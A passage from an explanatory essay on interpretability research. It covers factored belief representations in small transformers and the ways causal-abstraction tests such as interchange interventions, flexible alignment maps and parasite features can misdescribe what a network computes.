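This is again a product, so beliefs that start out independent stay independent after every token, and we can update each one without using the other. This is the paper's main proposition. The paper's theorem is that replacing the joint belief with the separate ones also loses no information in this case.

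The condition is restrictive because a token is a collider between the parts, so knowing the token would usually make them dependent. The product form excludes this dependence. It holds, for example, if we can infer from the token exactly what each part emitted.

The number of dimensions saved by representing the parts separately grows quickly with the number of parts. Five three-state parts have 3⁵ = 243 combinations of states, so a joint belief varies in 242 dimensions, while separate beliefs about each part vary in 5 × 2 = 10. With ten parts, the joint belief varies in 59,048 dimensions and the separate beliefs in 20.

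A network could use either form and predict equally well, but we can tell which one it uses by looking at its activations. For two parts with two states each, the joint belief consists of four probabilities, and the beliefs that are products form a curved surface inside a tetrahedron. Two numbers specify any point on this surface, but it extends in all three dimensions because it is curved. If the network stores the two beliefs separately, its activations lie in a flat square instead.

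### Five parts hidden in 433 tokens

Shai and colleagues combined five parts. Three were Mess3 processes, which each emit one of three symbols at each step, and two were "Bloch Walks", which each emit one of four. A Bloch Walk has no finite set of hidden states, but a vector with two free numbers serves as the belief, so the count of 10 dimensions still applies.

The five symbols make up one token. There are 3³ × 4² = 432 possible combinations, and a start-of-sequence token brings the vocabulary to 433. In one numbering from the paper, token 347 stands for the symbols 2, 1, 2, 0 and 3. The network receives only the token's identity, so its input doesn't indicate that tokens 346 and 347 share a symbol.

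The networks were GPT-2-style transformers with four layers and a 120-dimensional residual stream, trained to predict the next token in eight-token sequences. That stream is too narrow to hold all 242 dimensions of the joint belief, so Shai and colleagues also trained models with up to 480 dimensions. They repeated the experiment with sequences of 33 and 101 tokens and got similar results.

A linear map from the activations accurately recovered the beliefs about all five parts. A linear map can also extract these beliefs from a joint belief, so the number of dimensions is better evidence that the network stores them separately. Accounting for 95% of the variance in the activations took about 100 dimensions before training and 11 after. The joint form has 242 dimensions, but some vary very little, so it would have needed 135 by the same measure. The model had 480 dimensions, enough for the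 joint form, but it used the smaller, separate form.

To find where the network stores each belief, Shai and colleagues varied the symbols of one part while holding the other four fixed. The subspaces for the five parts had 14 dimensions in total when counted separately and 12 when combined, so they shared few directions. Shai and colleagues take this as a sign that the subspaces are at right angles, but subspaces can share no directions and still not be at right angles, like two lines that cross at 60 degrees. Measuring the angles directly gave more convincing evidence. During training, the two main directions for each part became nearly perpendicular to those for every other part.

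The separation begins before the first layer, in the table that converts each token into a vector. The network had already learned there which tokens share a symbol. The table had about 12 significant dimensions, which is the number needed to record three symbols with three options each and two with four.

The way transformers produce their output may partly explain this result. If the parts are independent, a token's probability is the product of the probabilities of its five symbols, so its logarithm is a sum with one term for each part. A transformer's last step computes such logarithms by adding contributions from the residual stream, which is easy if each part has its own directions. Shai and colleagues also note that, in their processes, the belief about a part corresponds one-to-one with the prediction of its next symbol. Their experiments therefore can't show whether a network tracks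 the hidden states themselves or only the predictions that follow from them.

### Parts that influence one another

Parts can affect one another and still be conditionally independent. In a second experiment, Shai and colleagues arranged the five parts in a chain, where each part's symbol determined how the next part behaved. For example, the second part had three sets of transition probabilities, and the first part's symbol determined which set it used.

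The hidden states of the parts are now correlated across the data. But the first part affects the second only through its symbol, and the token reveals that symbol. In the causal graph, the token blocks the path between the hidden states, so the beliefs can stay separate. The trained network again recovered all five beliefs, and only 10 dimensions were needed to explain 95% of the variance.

### What happens when noise breaks the independence

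In a third experiment, Shai and colleagues replaced each token, with probability $\varepsilon$, with a different token chosen at random. This makes the parts dependent given the tokens. For example, suppose a report gives the results of two fair coin flips, but one time in five it is replaced by one of the three false reports, chosen at random. If the report is "heads, heads", the first coin is heads with probability 0.87. If we then learn that the second coin landed tails, we know the report was false, and the probability that the first coin is heads falls to 0.5.

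Separate beliefs can't represent this link between the parts, so a network that uses them predicts less accurately than it could. Networks still learned them early in training, and at every noise level from 0 to 0.5, the activations collapsed to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred steps. With $\varepsilon$ up to 0.05, the activations stayed close to the factored form. From 0.1 upwards, they later spread into more dimensions, and the networks recovered some of the lost accuracy.

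Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a built-in preference for factored representations, even when these make their predictions less accurate. The experiment clearly shows the order in which the networks learn, but "preference" may be too strong a word. Training changes the weights in small steps, and the network tends to learn first whatever reduces the error fastest. Information about the state of each part improves the predictions more than information about the correlations between parts, so we would expect a network to learn about the parts first even if it had no special tendency to separate them.

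Recurrent networks, which carry a fixed-size memory from one token to the next, gave mixed results. With a 32-dimensional memory, a simple recurrent network needed 10 dimensions for 95% of the variance, much like the transformers. With 64 dimensions, it needed about 16. An LSTM, a recurrent network with a more elaborate memory, spread the variance over more dimensions even with a 32-dimensional memory. A linear readout recovered the five beliefs from every network, and all the networks were much closer to the factored form than to the joint one, including a network with enough memory for either. Shai and colleagues leave open why the transformers' results are clearer.

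### Splitting a process into modules

Shai and colleagues built their process from known parts. In *From monoliths to modules*, Boyd, Nowak and colleagues (2025) study the reverse problem of finding the parts when given only the whole process. They model each part as a transducer, a hidden Markov model that also takes inputs. When one transducer's output is another's input, the combined transition probabilities are the product of the separate ones, which is the same condition as above.

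One example is an agent that moves around a grid. "Left" and "right" change only its horizontal position, and "up" and "down" change only its vertical position, so a separate module can track each coordinate. On a 10 by 10 grid, a joint belief about the position takes 99 numbers, while two separate beliefs take 18 in total.

To decide which signal drives which, Boyd and colleagues use a conditional independence. If $X$ is the input of a module and $Y$ its output, then past outputs can't depend on future inputs once we know the past inputs:

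$$P(Y_{\text{past}} \mid X_{\text{past}}, X_{\text{future}}) = P(Y_{\text{past}} \mid X_{\text{past}})$$

Suppose $Y$ repeats a random signal $X$ one step later. The equation holds with $X$ as the input. If we take $Y$ as the input instead, the equation fails because the latest value of $X$ depends on a value of $Y$ that hasn't occurred yet. Boyd and colleagues measure the size of such failures, which they call acausality, and look for the arrangement of modules that minimises it. This method needs only the observable signals. If the hidden variables are also available, a related measure tests whether a module could have generated a given set of them. The theory covers only arrangements without feedback.

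*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extends this analysis to agents that respond to one another, where each agent's actions are the other's inputs. It proves that any process with two streams of tokens can be described as two agents in such a loop. The existence of a decomposition therefore doesn't distinguish one such process from another, and a decomposition is useful only if its parts are small.

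Their experiments also include a test by intervention, which Shai and colleagues' results lack. They trained a transformer on the actions of two agents, located the subspace for its belief about one of them, and replaced that belief with the one from a different sequence. This is close to an interchange intervention on a summary variable. The output moved about 98% of the way to the ideal prediction for the new combination of beliefs. So the network used its belief about each agent, and a researcher could change one without changing the other. The method didn't work for every process they tried.

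Ehrlich and colleagues then trained transformers on groups of two to five agents that pass messages around in a circle. With five agents, a joint belief has 59,048 dimensions, while separate beliefs have 40 in total. For three or more agents, the number of dimensions needed to explain 95% of the networks' variance differed by at most one from the number for separate beliefs.

The separation depends on seeing everything that passes between the agents. When Ehrlich and colleagues hid one agent's actions, the agents were no longer independent given the remaining tokens, much as recording only the price category removed an independence in the insurance example. Although the data stream was simpler, the best possible observer then needed about 22 dimensions instead of 8, and the networks needed an average of 27 instead of 16.

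This study supports the original result, but two of its four authors also worked with Shai, and it too used small transformers and synthetic data.

### Is there evidence from language models?

Shai and colleagues think large models plausibly factor their representations too. They reason that a model trained on so much data must be under extreme pressure to do so, because a joint representation of everything it has learned could never fit. But this rules out only storing the full joint belief. The model might keep some correlations and drop others, or use an approximation that doesn't divide into parts. Nobody knows, either, whether text comes from parts that are independent given the words.

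Three studies have looked for belief states in or near ordinary language models. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave six open models, including Llama-3.1-8B, prompts of 20,000 letters generated by hidden Markov models. The models had not been trained on these processes and had to work them out from the prompt. A linear map from the activations at the best layer accounted for 83% to 99% of the variation in the correct beliefs.

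For some processes, the activations contained more information about the hidden state than the next-token probabilities could explain. This helps resolve the ambiguity in Shai and colleagues' experiments. Replacing the belief in the later layers also shifted the models' predictions towards those that fit the new belief. However, Balcells and colleagues selected processes that the models predict well, and each prompt came from a single process. They leave processes with several parts to future work.

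Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, came closer to natural language. He had Gemma-2-2B write ordinary text while he nudged its activations in one of eight directions. The active direction was a hidden variable that moved around a ring, staying in place with probability 0.95 at each token. He then trained a 110-million-weight model on the text. A linear map from the trained model's activations accounted for 49% of the variation in the ideal belief about the variable.

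Most of that figure doesn't depend on knowing how the variable moves. A control model trained on text in which the variable jumped to any of the other seven directions reached 41% on the same documents, because it could recognise the active direction from the words alone. The remaining 8 points are the evidence that the first model had learned about the ring. There was only one planted variable, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model represents several variables separately.

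The third study, *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of features that form triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents, as belief states would. It found 13 candidates. A few also passed a test of whether position within the shape helps prediction beyond what any single feature provides, and the paper calls this preliminary evidence. None of the three studies shows a language model tracking several hidden parts of natural text in separate subspaces.

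### The opposite hypothesis

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, suspect that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled" representations, the opposite of factored ones. A representation is fractured if the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, such as one way of doing arithmetic for physics problems and another for calculus. It is entangled if things that ought to be independent affect each other, as when changing the hair colour in a generated picture also changes the leaves in the background.

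Their evidence comes from networks that each draw a single picture. Such a network takes the coordinates of a point and outputs the colour there, so each unit's response can also be viewed as a picture. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, an experiment in which networks evolved without a fixed goal. Kumar and colleagues used standard training to make a second network draw exactly the same skull.

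The evolved network built the skull from orderly components, and changing its weights varied the image in meaningful ways. The trained network's internal pictures were disorganised even though its output was identical, so correct output does not guarantee an orderly representation.

Kumar and colleagues describe the setting as a toy domain. They don't claim that evolution is a better way to train networks, or that every network trained in the standard way must be fractured. They offer the extension to large models as a hypothesis, as Shai and colleagues do with theirs.

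The two sets of experiments differ in whether a network benefits from learning shared structure only once. In Shai and colleagues' data, the parts occur in ever-changing combinations, so a network that learns each part once can predict combinations it has rarely seen. A network that draws only one skull gains nothing from representing the skull's symmetry once instead of learning each side separately. Natural text probably contains both kinds of case, since some patterns recur in many combinations and others appear only a few times. Kumar and colleagues expect fracture to do the most harm where training examples are sparse.

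The hypotheses also concern different properties of a network. Shai and colleagues measured how the activations store beliefs about each part, while much of what Kumar and colleagues call fracture concerns the mechanisms that do the computing. A network could store its belief about each part in a separate subspace and still update that belief by different mechanisms in different contexts.

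## Can an abstraction pass the tests and still misdescribe the network?

An abstraction can pass the tests and still badly misdescribe the network. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights, even though these models cannot do the task.

This score depends on the network and on the researcher's choice of alignment map, algorithm and inputs. A bad choice of any of these can produce a high score that depends little on how the network works.

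### Maps that do the computing themselves

Sutter and colleagues prove that any algorithm is an abstraction of any network if the alignment map can be any invertible function and five conditions hold. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts and digital images are. Different inputs must give different activations in every layer, so that no layer loses information about the input. For each possible output, every layer must have at least one state that leads to it. The network must have enough units, in the right order, to match the steps of the algorithm. Finally, the network must answer ordinary inputs correctly. The theorem covers interventions whose values come from actual runs of the network, the kind researchers use in practice.

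Such a map could work as follows in a network that adds three digits. If every input gives different activations, the map can identify the input from them, like a lookup table. Suppose it puts $x + y$ in one coordinate and a code for the whole input in the others. On the base input (1, 2, 3), the coordinates are 3 and the code for (1, 2, 3). Swapping in 9 from the source input (4, 5, 6) gives 9 and the code for (1, 2, 3). No input produces that combination, so the map can convert it into any unused state for which the network outputs 12. The swap then has the predicted effect, but the map added 9 and 3, and the network only had to be capable of outputting 12.

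The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could find such a map by training, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train one. They used invertible neural networks of various sizes as flexible maps and compared them with the rotations that distributed alignment search (DAS) uses. They began with a small network that compares two pairs of objects. With rotations, the variables for the two comparisons were much harder to find in the third layer than in the first two. With flexible maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so the results no longer indicated where the network keeps these variables. On an untrained copy of the network, the largest map still scored over 80%, on a task with two possible answers.

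They then tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on sentences like the one about Mary and John, in which one person gives something to another. Their algorithm uses one internal variable to record whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned, then outputs the other person's name. The Pythia model with 410 million weights begins to learn this task only around training step 3,000. Yet an eight-layer map matched the model to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training, including before the first step. The two smallest models never learn the task, but maps could match them to the algorithm too, and did so better before training than after. The maps therefore succeeded even where the theorem's last condition fails.

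One algorithm, which copies the first object into a variable before making any comparison, stayed at about 50% accuracy with every map. Further experiments suggested that the maps were too small for it.

Allowing only rotations makes the test harder to pass. In the 410-million-weight model, accuracy with a linear map roughly followed the model's own performance and approached 100% only at the end of training. But a rotation can find a variable only if the network stores it in a flat subspace, and there is growing evidence that networks store some variables in other ways. Researchers must therefore choose between a restricted map, which may miss a variable the network uses, and an unrestricted one, which can find almost any variable in almost any network. This is the dilemma in the paper's title. Sutter and colleagues point out that it has the same form as an earlier debate about probes, in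 which researchers proposed several ways to penalise complicated probes and never settled on one.

A better defence is to test whether a map generalises. Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names, and its accuracy was low on sentences with other names. A variable that records who is giving should work for any names, so this map had probably learned facts about particular names. The test is useful because it doesn't require knowing in advance how the network stores the variable.

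The new inputs must also differ from the old ones in a relevant way. The maps that succeeded on untrained models also worked on held-out sentences, as long as the names were familiar. A large enough map, trained on enough names, might even learn the general rule by itself. Researchers can check for this by fitting the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network, where a high score can't reflect anything the network has learned.

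### Illusions in a subspace

Rotations can mislead as well. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" that Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, summarise and extend. (Denis Sutter is the first author of both this paper and the one on flexible maps.)

The illusion needs two directions at right angles. Suppose a layer has two activations, $u$ and $v$. On ordinary inputs, $u$ is −1 for one class and 1 for the other, while $v$ is always 0. Later layers use only $v$. Swapping $u$ between runs therefore doesn't change the output, and neither does swapping $v$, because it is 0 in both runs.

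Now suppose we swap the diagonal direction, halfway between $u$ and $v$, from a source with $u = 1$ into a base with $u = -1$. The two states differ by (2, 0). The component of that difference along the diagonal is (1, 1), so the base state moves from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The output changes because $v$ is now 1. In ordinary runs the class of the input never affects $v$, but this swap makes it look as if the network uses the class to choose its output.

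Makelov and colleagues considered such results unfaithful because they rely on a direction that the rest of the network doesn't use. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine variable may also lie partly along an unused direction. Suppose the activations are (−1, −1) for one class and (1, 1) for the other, and later layers again use only $v$. The network's variable lies along the same diagonal as before, and half of it is still the unused activation $u$. But this time $v$ differs between the classes in ordinary runs, so the network does use the class. Wu and colleagues are right that an unused direction isn't enough to show that a result is unfaithful. We also have to know whether the direction that affects the output varies with the supposed variable in ordinary runs.

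The two-unit addition network from earlier is a borderline case. The algorithm with the variable $S = x + y$ passed every swap, but only because the alignment map could use the idle unit $h_2$. If we deleted $h_2$, the network would give the same answers, but we could no longer find $S$ in it.

### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* describes a broader class of false variables. A parasite feature combines two directions that the network does not connect: a discriminative direction, along which inputs of different classes have clearly different positions, and a steering direction, along which movement changes the output predictably. Unlike in Makelov and colleagues' illusion, the network may use both directions for other purposes, and they need not be at right angles.

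In a thought experiment, Sutter and colleagues add a unit to a language model that correctly writes "the key is" and "the keys are". The unit is −1 when the subject is masculine and 1 when it is feminine, and it has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect the model's behaviour. A map can combine this unit with the direction that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. Replacing the value along the combined direction in a sentence about a man with the value from a sentence about a woman then makes the model write "the man are". A researcher might conclude that the model uses gender to choose between singular and plural.

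To see how the method creates this connection, let $d$ be the position of the activations along the discriminative direction and $s$ their position along the steering direction. If the two directions are at right angles, the swap that Sutter and colleagues construct changes $s$ as follows:

$$s_{\text{new}} = s_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,(d_{\text{source}} - d_{\text{base}})$$

The alignment map sets the number $\lambda$. In ordinary runs, $s$ doesn't depend on $d$, and the network's causal graph needs no arrow between them. After the swap, $s$ depends on $d$ because the formula for the swap contains $d$, so the experiment itself adds an arrow that can be mistaken for part of the network.

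Their theorem gives conditions under which an invertible linear map can do this for every pair of inputs. Both directions must exist and must not be parallel. The classes must also be far enough apart, and each class must be compact enough, to satisfy

$$\frac{g}{w} > \frac{m + t}{2c}$$

Here $d$ is positive for one class and negative for the other, $c$ is its minimum distance from zero, and $w$ is the most it varies within a class. The output changes when $s$ rises above the threshold $t$ or falls below $-t$. On ordinary inputs, $m$ is the largest absolute value of $s$, and $g$ is the smallest distance between $s$ and either threshold.

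Suppose a network adds two-digit numbers, and $d$ is below −1 for sums without a carry and above 1 for sums with one, varying by at most 0.2 within each class. On ordinary inputs, $s$ is between −0.5 and 0.5 and the answer is right. Pushing $s$ above 1 makes the answer 10 too high, and pushing it below −1 makes the answer 10 too low. The left side of the inequality is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and the right side is 1.5/2 = 0.75, so the condition holds.

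Any $\lambda$ between 0.75 and 2.5 will work. With $\lambda = 1$, swapping from a sum with a carry into a sum without one raises $s$ by at least 2. This takes $s$ past 1 from any starting point, so the answer rises by 10, as if the swap had inserted a carry. Swapping between two sums of the same class moves $s$ by at most 0.2, so the answer stays the same. The supposed carry variable passes every test, although the network never used $d$ to compute the answer.

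The proof also assumes that the network's ordinary answers match the algorithm's, a condition the theorem doesn't list. Swaps within a class leave the output unchanged, so they agree with the algorithm only if the ordinary answers do. A network that adds correctly meets this condition, but a model that is supposed to choose verbs by gender does not.

Sutter and colleagues prove a similar theorem for rotations, with stricter conditions. A rotation must use the same direction to read the difference between two inputs and to change the base, so it can transfer only half of the difference in $d$ to $s$. In the example, $d$ would have to be beyond 1.5 on either side instead of 1, and each class would have to be more compact.

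### Gender and verbs in real models

Sutter and colleagues looked for the gender effect in Pythia-1b, a model with about a billion weights. They used sentence openings such as "The man next to the counter" and trained a map so that a feminine source would make a plural verb more likely. For swaps between subjects of the same gender, they required only that the swap not change the verb's number, because the model doesn't follow the invented rule by itself.

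The successful map was only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotated the activations and then applied an invertible linear transformation to two of the resulting coordinates. Trained on 400 pairs of sentences and tested on 50, it produced strong effects in many layers and outperformed a plain rotation.

They repeated the test on two other models. In Qwen2-1.5b, swaps in the best layer typically made the intended verb form about 17 times more likely relative to the other form, compared with about 8 times for a plain rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, both kinds of map reached a factor of about 12, possibly because plain rotations also find parasite features there. That would be a problem for ordinary DAS, but Sutter and colleagues leave the question open.

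A fourth experiment ran Llama-3.1-8B on sentences resembling restaurant reviews, such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding." The adjectives should determine whether the model calls the sentiment positive or negative. The map instead linked sentiment to the noun, with entertainment nouns counted as positive and food nouns as negative. Swapping the noun's category made the intended label 37 times more likely relative to the other label.

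### The carry that Llama may not use

Nobody would seriously propose that gender determines a verb's number, so this parasite feature is harmless. The carry in addition, however, is a reasonable hypothesis about how a network adds. Mueller and colleagues include it in their benchmark, where DAS with rotations located it poorly in Llama-3.1-8B.

With the slightly more flexible map, Sutter and colleagues could control the supposed carry very well at layer 20. For example, the base sum 27 + 64 = 91 has a carry and the source sum 18 + 11 = 29 does not, so after a successful swap the model answers 81 instead of 91. A researcher who saw only these scores might conclude that the carry was already there, in a form that rotations couldn't isolate.

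Sutter and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that conclusion. For the most convincing one, they trained new maps to change the answer by 1 when the source had a different carry, then by 2, and so on up to 9. Each map worked on at least 96.6% of the swaps. No method of addition has a carry that changes the answer by 7, yet the same procedure can find one, so finding a carry that changes the answer by 10 is very weak evidence for the conclusion.

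They also mapped the plane of two coordinates in which the learned variable lies. They moved randomly chosen prompts to each point of the plane and recorded how the output changed. Sums with and without a carry were well separated along one diagonal, but all lay in an area where the output didn't change. The areas where the answer rose or fell by 10 were separated along the other diagonal. The gender feature had the same pattern. By contrast, when they trained a map on genuine agreement between subjects and verbs in number, singular and plural prompts each lay in the area that produces the matching verb.

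Finally, they removed the two-dimensional subspace. Accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, whereas removing random two-dimensional subspaces left it at 99.12% on average. The carry subspace therefore mattered slightly more than a random one, but far less than it should if the model needed it. If the units digits are random, 45% of sums have a carry, and the model should have gotten many of those wrong. Sutter and colleagues treat the small drop as strong evidence, not proof, because other components might have compensated for the loss, as they do when attention heads are removed.

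These results show that success with this map is no reason to believe that Llama stores a carry. Llama might still store one in a form that no linear map can isolate.

The definition of a parasite feature is also less precise than the theorem. It requires the two directions to be causally independent, a phrase Sutter and colleagues say they use informally. They offer two conditions that they think should usually be sufficient. One is that the directions concern unrelated concepts, such as gender and verb number. The other is that moving along the discriminative direction doesn't affect where the output changes along the steering direction. The first is a judgement about the subject matter. It doesn't help with the carry, which is obviously related to adding 10, so the case there depends on the experiments.

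### Several algorithms for one network

More than one algorithm may fit even without a parasite feature. Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that causal abstraction is not identifiable, so the tests need not single out one algorithm or one alignment. Similarly, observational data can't distinguish between Markov equivalent graphs, but the ambiguity in causal abstraction can remain even after interventions.

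*Parasite Features* treats parasitic alignments and non-uniqueness as separate problems. Even if a network had only one possible alignment with an algorithm, that alignment could be parasitic. But parasites make non-uniqueness worse, because each unrelated pair of directions that meets the theorem's conditions allows another algorithm to fit.

Several algorithms can fit the same network without any of them being wrong. The two that fit the two-unit addition network never contradict each other, because the one that adds all three numbers at once is the other with $S$ left out. Algorithms that predict different results for the same intervention are a more serious problem, and a researcher needs a way to choose between them.

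Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, propose such a method and use it to audit 50 small image classifiers. Each image contains three handwritten digits in red or green ink. A digit counts as large if it is at least 5. The first digit, the pointer, selects the left of the other two digits if it is small and the right one if it is large. The network has to classify the selected digit as large or not.

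The auditor sees the networks only on images where large digits are red and small ones are green. On those images, a network that responds to shape and one that responds to colour behave identically. Each of the three digits has its own internal unit, which might respond to shape, to colour, only to both together, or to either one. All 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 candidate abstractions fit the observations, however many such images the auditor collects.

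The table gives the share of interventions that the intended abstraction mispredicts. This abstraction assumes that every unit responds to shape. The interventions change at most two variables, by recolouring a digit or replacing it with one of the other size.

| Networks | Number | Accuracy on observed images | Mispredicted interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ink always matched size in training | 5 | 100.0% | 52% |
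| Ink matched size 99% of the time | 5 | 99.7% | 6% |
| Ink matched size 90% or 50% of the time | 10 | 98.6% | 1% |
| Random mixture of rules, taught deliberately | 20 | 99.0% | 33% |
| Pointer's unit bypassed | 10 | 100.0% | 52% |

The 52% figure that Khanzadeh and colleagues emphasise is for the five networks in the first row, not an average over all 50. Those five had learned to use colour, and they scored highest on the observed images because colour is never misleading there. The ten bypassed networks happen to have the same figure for image edits.

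A more careful auditor could not have avoided the problem. If two candidate networks fit all the observations but respond differently to a share $D$ of the interventions, then any abstraction the auditor reports must mispredict at least a share $D/2$ of all interventions for one of the two networks. Khanzadeh and colleagues use this bound to calculate that any abstraction the auditor could report mispredicts at least 36% of the interventions, averaged over images, for some network that fits the observations.

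Their method repeatedly picks the intervention that is easiest to run among those for which the remaining candidates make different predictions, runs it on the network, and discards the candidates that were wrong. It stops when all the remaining candidates make the same predictions for every intervention up to a chosen size. This may leave several algorithms, which is a sensible way to handle non-uniqueness if we want to know the predictions.

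With image edits that change at most two variables, the method never needed more than six interventions, the fewest that can always tell 64 candidates apart using yes-or-no answers. Whenever the network's true abstraction was among the candidates, the remaining candidates correctly predicted the result of every intervention in the chosen range. Khanzadeh and colleagues checked this in 53,496 runs.

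### When no candidate is right

In the ten bypassed networks, the pointer's unit encodes whether the pointer is large, but the output depends instead on a separate set of units that respond to the pointer's colour. A probe of the pointer's unit would still support the intended abstraction, because the unit correctly identifies the size of 99% of digits even when the ink doesn't match.

The method still correctly predicts how these networks respond to edited images, but every candidate misdescribes their internals. All 64 predict that overwriting the pointer's unit can change which digit the network selects, when in fact overwriting it has no effect. The method tests only interventions on which the candidates disagree, so it never tests one that would reveal this shared error. With interchange interventions allowed, every run that covered changes to two variables ended with the candidates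 agreeing on a false conclusion.

Khanzadeh and colleagues recommend running some random interventions after the search. Twenty random interventions exposed 93% of these false conclusions. In a companion experiment on 18 other networks with continuous shades of ink, twenty exposed only 69%.

The audit is much easier than it would be in a language model, because Khanzadeh and colleagues built the networks so that each digit has exactly one unit to inspect, and they could list every candidate. In a language model, a researcher would first have to learn an alignment map, which brings back the problems of flexible maps and joined directions.

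### What the chosen inputs leave untested

Interchange interventions can also miss a wrong description if the inputs are too uniform, as the colour networks show. Suppose the base and source images both come from a set where large digits are red. A swap that inserts the unit's value for a large digit then also inserts its value for a red digit. The shape abstraction would therefore predict the result correctly every time, even if the network responds only to colour. The swaps establish that the network uses the unit to choose its output, without showing what the unit represents.

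Adding more inputs of the same kind doesn't help. Khanzadeh and colleagues trained ordinary image networks on up to 60,000 images with matching ink. The networks made no errors on new images of that kind, but after an edit to one digit's ink or size, half of their answers disagreed with the intended rule. When one training digit in ten had random ink or ink of the other colour, so that mismatches occurred, the disagreement eventually fell to 3%. The auditor also needs mismatched inputs, such as a small red digit or a large green one, which immediately distinguish the hypotheses.

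An explanation arguably only has to cover the inputs it is meant for. If large digits were always red wherever anybody used the network, "large" and "red" would be equally good labels for the variable, and neither would lead to a wrong prediction. But it is a mistake to assume that the chosen label will still fit when size and colour vary independently. This mistake is easy to miss in a language model, where a topic, a sentence structure and a set of names may always occur together in the test prompts.

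### Activations that no input produces

Interventions can also take the network too far from normal operation. Grant and colleagues (2025), discussed in *Parasite Features*, use "divergent representations" for directions that are inactive in ordinary runs but become active during an intervention. Some of this divergence is harmless because it doesn't affect later layers. Divergence is harmful when it activates a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. This happens in the illusion with $u$ and $v$, where the swap sets $v$ to 1, a value it never takes on any input.

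Interventions are informative because they break up patterns in the data, so rejecting every unusual state would be too strict. For example, we could distinguish a chain of perfect copies from a fork only by making one copy differ from the original. Similarly, a swap can combine values that never occur together in the data and so show that a network treats two variables separately.

An intervention can produce a new combination of familiar values or a value that never occurs on ordinary inputs. In the illusion, $v = 1$ never occurs, and a researcher could notice this by recording the range of $v$ on ordinary inputs. Parasite features can be harder to detect. The direction that controls a verb's number takes plural values in any sentence with a plural subject, so the altered state may resemble one that the model often reaches. It is abnormal, however, for a change of gender to produce that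 state. To detect this, we have to check whether the steering direction varies with gender in ordinary sentences whose subjects are all singular.

### Checks that would expose these failures

The most useful check is to run the same search for a variable that the network can't be using. If the search can fit a map to a carry that changes answers by 7, or to a gender that controls verbs, then fitting one to a plausible variable is little evidence that the network uses it. For flexible maps, running the search on an untrained copy of the network serves the same purpose. The maps being compared should be of the same kind and trained for the same amount of time, and the difference between their scores is the result that matters.

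*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* leaves the choice of map to be made case by case, and *Parasite Features* still recommends trying more flexible maps when simple ones fail. Reporting accuracy at several levels of flexibility would show how much of the result depends on the map. The test inputs should also include new names, formats or combinations of features, since testing only on new pairs of familiar prompts can hide memorisation.

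A researcher who has found a promising direction can then check that the part of it that affects the output differs between the classes in ordinary runs, without any swap. Removing the direction gives further evidence, as long as the researcher compares the effect with that of removing random directions and allows for backup components. Removing the supposed carry from Llama barely affected its accuracy. But when Feucht and colleagues disabled the 28 units they had identified in the same model, accuracy on ordinary addition collapsed, which is much better evidence that the model uses what they found.

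Some interventions should be random, including ones about which every hypothesis makes the same prediction. Khanzadeh and colleagues give a formula for how many are needed. To detect an abstraction that mispredicts a share $\rho$ of interventions, with a probability of at most $\beta$ of missing it, takes about

$$\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{\rho}$$

random interventions. For an abstraction that is wrong about one intervention in twenty, 60 are enough to find an error with 95% probability. The calculation covers only the kinds of intervention and input in the sample, so a researcher who never includes a small red digit could run thousands of them and still confuse shape with colour.

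## Does the higher-level description explain anything that the units do not?

A correct high-level description explains which differences between the units' states matter for the output. A record of what every unit did on one input doesn't contain this information. But the description doesn't give the network any power that its units lack, and anyone with the weights and enough time could derive it.

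Researchers often say that an algorithm "emerges" from the units, sometimes meaning that the behaviour is hard to predict from the parts. This is true of many networks. McGrath and colleagues had every weight of their model, but its response to losing a layer still surprised them. Causal abstraction doesn't depend on unpredictability, since a simple algorithm can also be an abstraction of a network whose behaviour is easy to predict.

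"Emergent" can also describe a pattern that we state in terms of summary variables, as when "the carry is 1" covers many different states of the units. Causal abstraction supports claims of emergence in this sense and makes them testable.

Causal abstraction doesn't support the most ambitious claim, that the whole has causal power beyond that of its parts. In the two-unit addition network, we set the summary variable $S$ to 9 on the input (1, 2, 3) by setting the units to 12 and 6. The network's ordinary equation for the output then gives 12, as the algorithm predicts. If $S$ had causal power of its own, the output would sometimes differ from what the units' equations predict. It never does, because the computer calculates only those equations.

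### Causes at the right level of detail

The philosopher James Woodward holds that an explanation should tell us what would have happened if things had been different. Stephen Yablo, another philosopher, imagines a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red and pecks at a scarlet triangle. Explaining the peck by the triangle's being scarlet is too specific, since the pigeon would have pecked at a crimson one too, while explaining it by the triangle's being coloured is too general, since the pigeon ignores blue. Yablo calls the triangle's redness proportional to the peck. Woodward's standard also favours redness as the explanation, because it tells us what the pigeon would do with other triangles.

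The carry is the proportional cause of 27 + 35 having 6 tens instead of 5. Citing the units digits 7 and 5 is too specific, since any of the 45 pairs that produce a carry would have had the same effect, and saying only that the units digits were not both zero is too general, since 1 and 2 would have given 5 tens.

In terms of conditional independence, a proportional cause is the coarsest summary that screens off the details from the effect. Once we know the tens digits and the carry, the units digits don't help us predict the number of tens. Whether a summary screens off the details is a fact about the system as well as a matter of convenience. In the insurance example, "cheap plan" was not a proportional cause of a successful claim, because one cheap plan paid out 90% of the time and the other 10%.

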